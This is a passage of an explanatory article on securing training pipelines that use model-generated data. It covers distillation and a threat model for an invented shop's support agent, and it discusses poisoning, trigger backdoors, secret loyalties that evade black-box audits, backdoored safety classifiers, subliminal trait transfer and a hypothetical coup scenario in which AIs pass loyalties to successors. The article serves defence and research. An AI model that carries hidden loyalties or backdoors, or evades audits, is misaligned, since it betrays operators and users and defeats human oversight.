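# Securing machine-learning systems that are trained on model-generated data

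## How models come to be trained on other models' output

Generated data is training data that a machine-learning model produced: answers, program code, labels, or records of actions. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes it as common at almost every stage of building a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. Developers use teachers because the supply of fresh web text has levelled off and the web holds little of some kinds of text they want, such as long written-out reasoning. The practice can also pass a flaw, a bias or a planted behaviour from one model to the next, through files that hold ordinary text and no malicious program. To secure such a system, a developer has to know which models fed it, who controlled them, and what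 the usual protections can catch.

### What training does

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

Training adjusts a model's next-token probabilities to fit a body of text. The training program gives the model a passage and looks up the probability p that the model assigned to the token that came next. It then computes a loss, −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The program uses calculus to find, for every weight, the direction of change that would reduce the loss, moves all the weights a tiny step in that direction, and takes the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens, the weights determine the model's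 knowledge and behavior, but no individual weight contains a record of which documents changed it.

The K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documented the usual sequence of training stages in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models. Pre-training for the largest model used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, and about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material followed. These stages produce a base model. Developers make the finished product from it by fine-tuning, which trains the same weights by the same method on a smaller, chosen dataset. The last round of fine-tuning for the largest K2-Horizon model used 330 billion tokens, while other projects use a few thousand examples. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores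 the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

### The uses of generated data

Pre-training uses the largest quantities of model-generated data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied rephrasing, a popular method in which a model is told to rewrite a web page as, say, a tutorial or a mathematics problem with a worked solution. The new version is added to the training set alongside original pages. Models trained on the rewritten mathematics problems averaged 15.31 over twelve benchmarks, against 13.77 for the best ordinary web corpus in the comparison. A rewriting model with 1 billion weights worked slightly better than one with 27 billion. The generator can therefore be small and cheap to run, so a great many people can make and publish such a corpus.

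About 10 trillion of the pre-training tokens in *K2-Horizon* were synthetic, and four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. Some of the synthetic text came from Nemotron-CC, a public collection of web data from the chip maker NVIDIA. After the team dropped the lower-quality parts, about three quarters of what remained was synthetic: rephrased pages, translations, and questions with answers that NVIDIA had generated from web documents. A developer can therefore take in a great deal of generated data that is labelled as web data.

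Teacher-written answers are the most familiar kind. For the same models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions to some 250 million mathematics problems, totaling about 1.2 trillion tokens. The team discarded solutions that broke off or contained stray control tokens, but did not compare the rest with known answers. It reasoned that a model learns from every token, so a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of sound steps. That is a fair argument for accidental errors, which are scattered, but not for errors that somebody placed on purpose or that a teacher repeats in the same form every time. Such repetition does occur. When GPT-OSS wrote programming exercises for the project, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often with a rocket emoji. The team noticed the phrase and could delete it easily because its wording and position were always the same.

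Models also label text, including text that people wrote. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had Google's Gemma-4-31B-it translate English documents into twelve Indian languages and then grade each translation from 0 to 100. NVIDIA accepted translations that scored 75 or more, and the model rewrote and regraded the rest. NVIDIA concedes that a model may favour its own translations. The *K2-Horizon* team sorted 7.75 billion web documents into quality tiers using three automatic classifiers. One of these, FineWeb-Edu, learned to rate educational value from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, as Niklaus and colleagues explain. Llama's ratings therefore helped determine which human writing other models would be trained on. Models can also replace people in providing preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. Training on these labels raises the probability of the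 better answer and lowers that of the worse one.

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step. The record of what it saw and did, called an agent trace, can be used to train other agents. *Marathoner* (2026) had Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, always with internet access, and used the 40,820 successful traces to fine-tune a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which presents an agent for statistical testing, collected 4,611 traces from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept 3,851. It required a valid format and a conclusion that matched the answer key, and it removed any sign of the key itself. Such filters mainly check the teacher model's result. They don't establish how the model reached it or, when the model could browse the web, whose pages it read.

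A model can also learn from its own logged outputs. The 3.7- and 7-billion-weight versions of *K2-Horizon* tended to repeat themselves endlessly after training on long tasks. The team searched the models' outputs for these loops, made preference pairs from them, and briefly trained the models on the pairs. In *Steer, Don't Tell* (2026), a failed attempt at a mathematics problem gets a diagnosis and a hint, the model continues from a sound part of the attempt, and the new version enters the training set if its answer passes a check. Some systems learn from their own logs while in service, so their users write part of the training data. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), warns that a model may train continuously on data from its daily operation.

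### Two forms of distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student can be trained on the text the teacher generates or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token.

Suppose that after the words "The capital of Australia is", a teacher model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.07 to "Sydney", and the rest to other words. In distillation from sampled text, the teacher samples one token from these probabilities. The student model trains on that token as it would on any text, with the loss −log p_S(x), where x is the sampled token and p_S(x) is the probability the student assigns to it. The sampled token is usually "Canberra", which gives the student no information about the 0.07 the teacher assigned to "Sydney".

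In distillation from the full next-token probabilities, the student receives the whole list. Training then shrinks the distance between the teacher's distribution p_T and the student's p_S, usually in the form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) · log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. At any one position, training on many sampled tokens would push the student in the same direction on average, but training on the probabilities does so in one pass and without sampling noise.

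NVIDIA trained the smaller of its two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* by distillation on 1 trillion tokens. At each position, the student received the teacher's scores for the 128 most likely tokens, plus one entry for the total remaining probability. The loss gave a weight of 0.9 to the divergence between the student's and teacher's predictions and 0.1 to ordinary next-token prediction. The passages came from an existing pre-training corpus. The teacher's influence came through the scores, so someone reading the passages would not see it.

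Training a student on the teacher's full probabilities requires closer access to the teacher. Commercial services mostly return only text, so a developer who wants the probabilities normally has to run the teacher on their own machines. The work is also much simpler when both models divide text into the same tokens. NVIDIA owned both the teacher and the student. It also used a variant called on-policy distillation for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). In this variant, the student writes the text and several specialised teachers provide the target probabilities for each step.

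### When the teacher belongs to someone else

Collecting sampled text requires no such access. Anyone who can query a model can collect its answers, and who may do so became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The advisory calls distillation itself legitimate and useful but objects to the scale and methods of these campaigns, alleging that the firms broke the American companies' terms of use and hid behind resellers and relay services.

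There is little doubt that Chinese developers distil American models, although China's foreign ministry has spoken of "unfounded accusations or smears" (Chan, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, Associated Press, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes several cases, including a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people who know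 the Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

The student model's security depends less on the legal dispute than on who controls its training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, to make the answers less useful as training data. A developer who buys answers from someone else's model therefore cannot assume that other customers get the same ones. If the developer uses a relay service, the text also passes through a third party. The developer also may not know which other models' output the teacher was trained on. The agencies' advisory alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Kimi K3 wrote agent traces for both *Marathoner* and *K2-Horizon*. If the allegation is right, both derive indirectly from Claude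 Fable 5, which their makers did not choose as a source.

### Security terms and the conventional defences

Security engineers begin with a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can know and do. Liang and colleagues describe a case in which an attacker can alter some of the data that one developer uses to train a model. A second developer then trains a new model on the first model's answers to questions that the attacker cannot influence. A threat model also marks trust boundaries, the points where data or control passes between parties that deserve different degrees of trust. Answers from another company's model cross such a boundary, and so does a public dataset when someone downloads it.

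Poisoning is the alteration of training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may want to damage the model generally or slant its output on one subject. A backdoor is a narrower effect, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase or a small visual mark. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) mentions an image classifier whose backdoor made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A trait is a lasting disposition of a model, such as a preference, a bias or a tendency to cheat, and it needs neither a trigger nor an attacker.

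Organisations that build models already have defences from ordinary software. Malware scanners compare files with signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malicious programs, and block or isolate any that match. Perimeter controls, such as passwords, permissions, firewalls and separate networks, limit who and what can reach a system. In code review, a second programmer, often helped by automatic tools, checks a change for mistakes and hidden functions before it takes effect. OWASP recommends all of these defences where models are developed, including virus scanning on engineers' machines, access only for those whose work requires it, separate areas for collecting data and for training, and audits of third-party code. It also recommends integrity checks, which let a recipient tell whether a file has changed since it was approved. These use a checksum, a short number computed from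 the file, and a digital signature, which ties that number to a person or company.

### Model collapse

Generated data can also do harm with no adversary anywhere. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety when successive models train on their predecessors' output. Xie and Hu write the training data of round t as a mixture:

D_t = (1 − λ_t) · D_0 + λ_t · p_t

Here D_0 is the human data, p_t is the current model's output, and λ_t is the share of generated data. Every model misses some rare material because its training sample is finite and its fit is imperfect. If λ_t is large, the next model trains on data in which that material is already scarcer. Without human data, anything missing from one round's sample cannot reappear, and in the simplest mathematical version the process ends with a single output repeated forever. As common patterns crowd out unusual ones, the text starts to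 sound formulaic.

It is not clear how close current practice comes to model collapse. Xie and Hu report that even a small share of generated data can start a collapse, but that mixtures stay stable below certain limits, which depend on the task. They also report that keeping the original human data in every round helps. The *K2-Horizon* models were trained on data that was nearly half synthetic, and they are competitive with others of their size. This is evidence against rapid collapse, but it mostly tests a single step from teacher to student, while the theory concerns many steps.

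Developers also try to make generated data more varied. For *It's All Training* (2026), the French company PleIAs and its academic partners built a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. They tied generated answers to passages from the articles and varied the questions by type, difficulty, style, language and imagined reader. The *K2-Horizon* team measured variety by compression, since repetitive text compresses more, and revised its generators until their output compressed almost like natural text.

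Such measures address collapse but not the other dangers. Poisoning is deliberate and can work in a single round of training. A teacher model can also pass a trait to its student in one round with no drop in quality. In what researchers call subliminal learning, this can happen even when the training data is unrelated in meaning to the trait. A student with a backdoor may write varied and accurate text whenever the input lacks the trigger.

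## Drawing the threat model

Building a threat model for a training pipeline starts with drawing the pipeline and ends with ranking the threats. The steps in between are to work out who can influence each part, what an attacker could want and know, and what can go wrong without an attacker. Most of this comes from ordinary software security. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's supplement to its existing procedure, written so that security engineers and data scientists could discuss a design without learning each other's field. But each step changes somewhat when a product learns its behaviour from text.

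In an invented example, an online furniture shop wants a support agent that answers customers, looks up orders and pays refunds of up to €200. The shop downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 answers to questions from old customer emails. The answers come from a rented teacher model, which the shop accesses through a reseller. It also trains the model on 4,000 traces of a second model handling returns in a test copy of the shop, where that second model can open couriers' tracking pages and manufacturers' manuals on the web. After launch, the shop trains the agent further every week on about 6,000 of the agent's own logged conversations, which it selects using customer ratings and a judging model.

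### The pipeline and its feedback

The drawing has a box for every model and data store, and an arrow wherever text or weights pass between them. In the shop's case, emails go to the teacher, and its answers go to a training store. Web pages go to the second model, and its traces go to the same store. Arrows run from the store and the base model to the agent. The agent's conversations pass through the judging model and back into the store. This path is easy to forget because it carries nothing until after launch. The shop knows little about the data used to train the teacher and the judge, but it should still draw arrows for that data and mark them with question marks.

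The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide, identifies the storage that holds models between stages as another point of attack. Different teams usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and someone with write access to that storage could alter the weights.

Ordinary programs seldom help to write their next version. A model in a pipeline like the shop's is both a source of training data and a recipient of it, so a single compromise can persist across generations. A simple formula gives a feel for this. Let x_t be the share of the conversations selected in week t that show some fault, such as refunds for goods that don't qualify. Then

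x_{t+1} = a + g · x_t

Here a is the share that new interference adds each week, and g is the fraction of one week's fault that training and selection carry into the next. If g is below 1, the fault settles at a / (1 − g). Suppose someone places six bad conversations a week among the 6,000, so a is 0.1%. The fault then settles at 12 conversations a week if g is 0.5 and at 60 if g is 0.9. When the interference stops, the fault halves every week in the first case and takes almost seven weeks to halve in the second. If g is 1, the fault never fades, and if g is above 1, it grows even without new interference.

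Real training is less regular than this, and g is unlikely to stay constant, but the formula still shows why the selection rule matters. Customers rate undeserved refunds well, which raises g. For ordinary planted text, g is probably low, since Liang and colleagues found that such text rarely spreads from a model to the next one trained on its answers. A fault that appears in everyday conversations is much more likely to spread.

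### Who can influence each arrow

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), offers a useful checklist for this step. It lists four capabilities an attacker may have against a generative model. Training data control means inserting or changing training examples. Query access means sending inputs to the model. Resource control means changing documents or web pages that the model will read as it works, and model control means changing the weights.

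These capabilities overlap in the shop. Every customer has query access and, because the shop trains on its logs, a little training data control. The owner of a courier's website has resource control over the second model. If the owner changes the page while the shop is recording a trace, they also write part of the training data, an attack known as environment poisoning.

In *AI Integrity*, a report on tampering with advanced models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that poisoning the later stages of training mostly requires an insider, because companies keep that data private. They make an exception for models that keep learning from their users. An attacker could coax such a model into bad answers and give each one a thumbs-up, without breaking into anything. The exception applies to the shop, because its model learns from users in this way.

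In conventional software, permission to edit a customer record is very different from permission to edit the program. The difference is much smaller with a language model, because data can act as instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses in applications built on language models to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. They compare this problem to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Training can make the effect last. A sentence in an old email might steer the teacher model as it writes an answer, and a student model trained on that answer could then behave the same way when no such email is present.

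So each arrow needs two lists, one of the people who may change the file and one of the people who can affect what it contains. The second is usually longer, and it can change without notice. For example, some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace what is on them. Marshall and colleagues advise reviewers to assume that the training data and its provider are compromised. They also suggest that reviewers imagine attacking such sources to harm a competitor, which is a good way to fill in the second list.

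### What an attacker could want

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers' aims into four groups, all of which apply to the shop's agent. An attacker might want private information, such as the names and addresses in the old emails, which the agent could memorise and repeat. An attacker might also want to make the agent useless, to use it for material that the shop forbids, or to keep it working but acting in the attacker's favour, for instance by approving any refund request that contains a certain phrase.

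Some attacks of this last kind are much easier to detect than others. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage shows up in performance tests. So does a general slant, since a model that always prefers one brand of sofa will do so whenever someone asks. A backdoor, however, can go undetected in all of these tests.

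A programmer can't read and delete a model's bad behaviour the way they could a malicious function in ordinary software. OWASP explains that backdoors are difficult to find because there is no code to review, people can't interpret the weights by reading them, and testers mostly try normal cases. The threat model should therefore describe each of the attacker's aims as behaviour that testers can look for, such as "refunds an item after 60 days if the message contains a certain phrase".

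The most ambitious aim on record is a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term for a model that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without anyone disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a state, a company or an executive of the firm that built the model. Their summary, *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), adds that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose. It also describes two ways in which one loyalty can be broader than another. The model may act only when given a password or look for opportunities in every conversation, and it may do one fixed thing or use its own judgement about what would help the principal.

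A narrow secret loyalty is close to an ordinary backdoor. For example, the furniture shop's agent might push one manufacturer's chairs whenever a customer mentioned back pain, because the manufacturer had arranged it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models with narrow loyalties from small open models at three scales. Auditors who questioned them without seeing the weights caught few. They did better when they knew who the principal was, but detection stayed low. Monitoring the training data, however, reliably identified the poisoned samples.

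Kwon and colleagues point out that a loyalty, unlike misbehaviour that emerges by accident, has a particular beneficiary, so a defender can list likely principals and test for each. These audits suggest that such a list helps less than one would hope when the auditor can only ask questions. In May 2026, Kwon and colleagues listed it as an open question whether current methods could produce the broad kind of loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act.

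The feedback arrow matters here too. Davidson (2026), in *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, gives the example of a hidden goal to serve one person and pass the same loyalty on to other powerful AIs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this might begin. A chief executive who had replaced staff with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation loyal, and that generation would do the same to its successors. Both scenarios are hypothetical and depend on models doing much of the work of building models. A furniture shop can leave them out of its threat model, but a laboratory whose models write training data for their successors can't. Its drawing should include the people at the top of the company among those who can influence an arrow.

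### What the attacker knows

Security researchers call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, black-box if the attacker can see almost nothing, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge is somewhere in between. For poisoning, knowing the weights matters less than knowing which text gets into training and what the filter rejects.

Insiders can inspect the filter, which Banerjee and Aarne note lets them write poisoned examples that suit it. They also suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data. Outsiders who seed the public web can't tell whether their text will survive the filter or have the effect they want, but this has not always stopped them. By Banerjee and Aarne's account, in 2025 a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and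 users could then get around the model's safety limits. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker needs only a few hundred documents regardless of the size of the corpus, they don't have to know much about the rest of it.

An intruder in ordinary software usually needs some technical skill to find a flaw in the code. The Coalition for Secure AI observes that attacks on models may require no hacking expertise, only an understanding of how to write inputs that change the model's behaviour. The shop's customers can guess that ratings affect the model, and they can watch the results. A patient fraudster could plant a few conversations, wait for the next version, test it and adjust. This allows about fifty attempts a year, compared with one if the firm trained its model only once.

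The safest threat model assumes that the attacker knows how the filter works. Technical reports often describe the filter, staff who leave still know how it works, and a defence that fails once someone understands it offers little protection.

### Failures that need no attacker

Security guidance tends to cover only deliberate attacks. NIST's taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. OWASP calls false facts that reach a training set by accident a real risk, but considers them outside the scope of security.

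The boundary between accidents and attacks is hard to draw for generated data. An accidental fault spreads by the same routes as a planted one, and an investigator who finds it often can't tell at first which it is. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 was found to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origins, but it would have looked the same to a user if someone had caused it deliberately. A software company can send bugs and break-ins to different teams, but here both kinds of fault require finding the records, removing them and retraining the model.

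The shop has several such failures to list. The teacher may confidently repeat the same mistake about the law on returns in thousands of answers. The reseller may switch to a cheaper model without saying so (OWASP lists silent updates among the risks of hosted models). The judging model may score long replies higher, which will make the agent wordier each week. Unusual questions may drop out of the weekly selection until the agent handles them badly, a small case of model collapse. Even if everyone involved is honest, the teacher may also pass on a trait by subliminal learning, which a filter that looks for bad content would miss.

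### Ranking the risks

The ranking depends on how easily each threat could occur, how much harm it would do, how long it might go unnoticed and how hard it would be to undo. Vassilev and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk open because it depends on the use. Marshall and colleagues grade targeted poisoning as critical by default and compare it to malware that lets an intruder stay on a network. They grade poisoning that only spoils the data one level lower, as important, and compare it to an attack that knocks out a valuable service.

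The difficulty of undoing a fault deserves more weight than software engineers may be used to giving it. They repair a fault by changing the lines of code that cause it. A model has no such lines, so the repair may mean going back to older weights and training again on cleaner data, if the firm kept both. Suppose a fault enters the shop's agent with the training of week 3, and someone notices at the end of week 12. All the conversations from weeks 4 to 12 came from an affected agent, so 54,000 records are suspect, more than the whole set of purchased answers. The shop can withdraw them only if it recorded which version of the agent produced each one.

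The table gives one reasonable result for the invented shop, with 1 as the most urgent.

| Arrow | Who can influence it | What they could want | What they must know | Failure with no attacker | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged conversations to weekly training | Any customer | Refunds outside the rules | That good ratings count | Wordy or over-generous replies win; rare questions vanish | 1 |
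| Web pages to the 4,000 traces | Owners of courier and manufacturer sites, or intruders there | Steer the agent to a page or product | Which pages the second model opens | Outdated manuals | 2 |
| Training store to agent | Staff, or anyone with a stolen staff password | A backdoor; theft of customer emails | File formats and the filter | Someone loads the wrong file | 3 |
| Teacher to the 50,000 answers | The teacher's maker; the reseller | A slant; worse answers for suspected copiers | Nothing about the shop | Repeated errors, inherited traits, a silent change of model | 4 |
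| Judging model to selection | Its maker; staff who write its instructions | Let chosen records through | How it grades | Favours a style over correctness | 5 |
| Old emails to teacher | Past customers | Slip instructions to the teacher | That the shop would reuse emails | Private details end up in answers | 6 |
| Base model to agent | Its publisher; anyone who can alter the download | A backdoor in every product built on it | Nothing about the shop | Unknown traits | 7 |

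The weekly loop comes first because thousands of strangers can write to it, a successful attacker gains money, and the effect of an attack can reinforce itself. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main attackers, arguing that tampering with a frontier model is hard and earns less than ransomware. That is sensible for the systems they consider, but a fraudster who wants €200 from a furniture shop has a much easier job. States, which head their list, have little reason to target such a shop.

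Strategic loyalty ranks too low to appear in this table for a similar reason. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty could do catastrophic harm only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that the principal can train the loyalty into the model. A small support agent with a refund limit is far from meeting all three.

The judging model's middle rank is the most disputable. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples put a backdoor into a safety classifier without reducing its robustness enough for testers to notice. If the shop fine-tuned its judge on its own logs, the judge would rank near the top.

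Limiting what a model's output can do lowers the rank of some threats, even if no attacker is caught. Vassilev and colleagues recommend treating a model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a bad output can do little harm. If a person had to approve every refund above €20, the threat in the first row would matter much less, whatever the agent had learned.

### What the published guidance covers

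Several published guides can help with drawing a threat model, and they complement each other fairly well. NIST's taxonomy is the best source of terms for an attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. Microsoft's guide is the most practical in a meeting because its first part supplies questions for a security review, including how anyone would know that the data had changed, whether they could trace a problem to the moment it entered, and whether they could go back to an earlier model. OWASP's guide goes further into controls and their limits. The Coalition for Secure AI has the fullest account of what to record.

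None of them treats a model-written dataset as its main case. Microsoft's dates from November 2019, and its review questions cover public datasets, user input and outside data providers, but not whether a model wrote the data. A reader can stretch "data provider" to include a rented teacher model, and the advice to assume that the provider is compromised then works quite well. NIST's discussion of poisoned data for generative models concerns scraped websites and the people who contribute instructions and feedback. It also lists data scoring as a new kind of dependency, which would cover the shop's judging model.

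The Coalition for Secure AI comes closer. It lists distillation among the techniques that bring another model into training, and says developers must document that model's origin and dependencies. Its proposed manifest for training data lists sources with exact versions, places of origin, checksums and processing steps. These are straightforward to record for a downloaded teacher, but a rented teacher is a service with no file to checksum. The shop could record only a model name and a date, and would have to trust the reseller that both were right.

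OWASP covers the feedback loop best. Its guide states that training data collected while a system is running can be poisoned. It also recommends adding harmless examples to outnumber poisoned ones, and mentions artificial variations on existing samples as a way to get them. This advice needs care, because using a model to generate the variations adds another data supplier, and *A research agenda for secret loyalties* mentions forthcoming work in which diluting poisoned data strengthened some backdoors.

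OWASP's better-known ranking of risks for language-model applications is less helpful on this subject. The previous edition's poisoning entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, recommends that developers track where data came from and vet vendors, but doesn't mention training data produced by a model. OWASP (2026) replaced that edition on 3 August. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a summary by the security company Invicti, supply-chain risks now rank fourth and poisoning fifth, and the poisoning entry has expanded to include the subversion of fine-tuning.

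### Would a hardened pipeline be enough?

Many security engineers would call this threat model too elaborate. They would argue that an attacker has no way in if a firm locks down its training systems, gives each person and program only the access that the work requires (the principle of least privilege), and checks every file.

Marshall and colleagues insist that conventional security matters more than ever, because an intruder who gets into the underlying systems can make the model do anything. If Banerjee and Aarne are right that outsiders can't reach most fine-tuning data, access controls are the reason. Checking the model's files also works. A checksum reveals when an attacker has swapped the model for another, and crude changes to the weights make the loss jump compared with saved copies. These measures deal with most of the danger in the table's third row and with tampered downloads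 in the seventh.

These controls do much less for the first row. Least privilege removes access that nobody needs, but a loop that learns from customers' conversations needs what customers write. A checksum on the 50,000 answers can prove only that the file is the one the reseller sent. The controls also don't stop an executive who has the authority to override them, and least privilege doesn't help when a teacher model gives wrong answers that nobody intended.

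The shop could stop training on its logs, which would remove the top row entirely. For a small firm, that may well be the right decision. A threat model has to include the feedback arrow to show that this is the connection to cut, and a list of user accounts and open ports would leave it out.

### Does generating the data in-house help?

Another common view is that the risk comes from buying data. If the shop ran its own teacher model, the argument goes, it would have fewer outsiders to worry about and so a smaller attack surface (fewer places where an attacker could act).

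The drawing would certainly no longer include the reseller, or the risk that the teacher's maker degrades answers for customers it suspects of distillation, as the US agencies advised American companies to do. The shop could also keep using one version of the teacher, which would rule out unannounced changes.

The remaining risk comes from how the teacher itself was made. A furniture shop can't train a large model from scratch, so "in-house" means downloading one, along with anything its publisher or training data put into the weights. Larger firms also use other companies' models. NVIDIA builds its own teachers but still used Google's Gemma to translate documents and grade the results. It is convenient for the shop to pick a teacher made from the same base model as its agent, but doing so also creates the conditions in which subliminal learning works best.

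A firm that runs the teacher itself also gives its own staff more power. The same few employees might write the teacher's instructions, run it, filter its answers and train the student on them, whereas before they would have had to collude with a supplier. OWASP warns that an organisation can be part of its own AI supply chain, because data and models come from different departments. It recommends assessing internal teams as if they were vendors, though few firms are likely to do so when a colleague shares a folder.

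On balance, in-house generation is better for a firm that can keep proper records and separate those jobs. The benefit comes more from being able to investigate afterwards than from a smaller attack surface. If the firm stores the teacher's weights, prompts and settings, it can rerun a suspicious prompt and see whether the answer came from the teacher or from someone who edited the file.

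## Network and access controls

Passwords, permissions, firewalls and separate networks are still the main protection for the parts of a training pipeline that only the developer needs to access. They offer much less protection against attacks through material that the pipeline takes in on purpose. The pipeline's accounts have permission to fetch web pages, a teacher model's answers and agent traces, so an attacker who can influence that content doesn't need to break in.

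### What the controls still protect

The most valuable files are the weights, which an intruder could alter or copy. Even a copy is useful, because the intruder can test attacks on it in private and use only those that work. A developer that runs its own teacher model has to guard that model's weights as well as the student's.

Write access to the datasets matters almost as much. An intruder who can write to the training store can add any number of examples, even after the filter has run. The list of questions for the teacher needs the same protection as the answers, because whoever chooses the questions also chooses which parts of the teacher's behaviour reach the student.

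Pipelines also depend on credentials that software supplies automatically, such as the key for a rented teacher model, the token that publishes new versions of a dataset, and the login that an agent uses while recording traces. An attacker who steals the publishing token can send a poisoned update under the dataset's name to everyone who trusts it. Giving each job its own short-lived credentials limits the damage from a theft.

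Anyone who controls a training machine can change the training program, the filter's settings or the saved copies of the model, and a review of the data would not reveal these changes. These machines are fairly easy to isolate because a training run has to read from one approved store and write to another, and it seldom needs the internet.

Good controls keep an attacker from learning about the model and its training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, show that an attack can work without this knowledge. Their assumed attacker can place documents in a web corpus but knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the data or the later training stages.

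### Poisoned public documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the experiments behind the figure of 250 documents that Banerjee and Aarne cite. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The poison taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity:

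perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(x_i) )

Here n is the number of tokens in a passage and p(x_i) is the probability a model assigns to the i-th token given the tokens before it. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and high for random tokens. In these tests, text whose perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger was already visibly broken.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest, yet the results were much the same. A larger model is trained on more clean text, which should dilute the poison, but it also needs fewer examples to learn, and Souly and colleagues suggest that this makes up for the dilution.

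The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. This may not hold for every kind of poison, and the section on filtering discusses an attack called Phantom Transfer.

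These results have important limits. Gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm. Anthropic, which took part in the research, says in its summary that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argues that getting documents into the corpus is harder for attackers than writing enough of them, because an attacker who could guarantee a place for one web page could make that page longer. That is a fair point, though a place in the corpus may not be so hard to get. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical public corpus.

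Souly and colleagues stopped before the later stages of training, which might have removed the backdoor. This was the largest gap in their work, and Hu and colleagues partly filled it a year later. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was supposed to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

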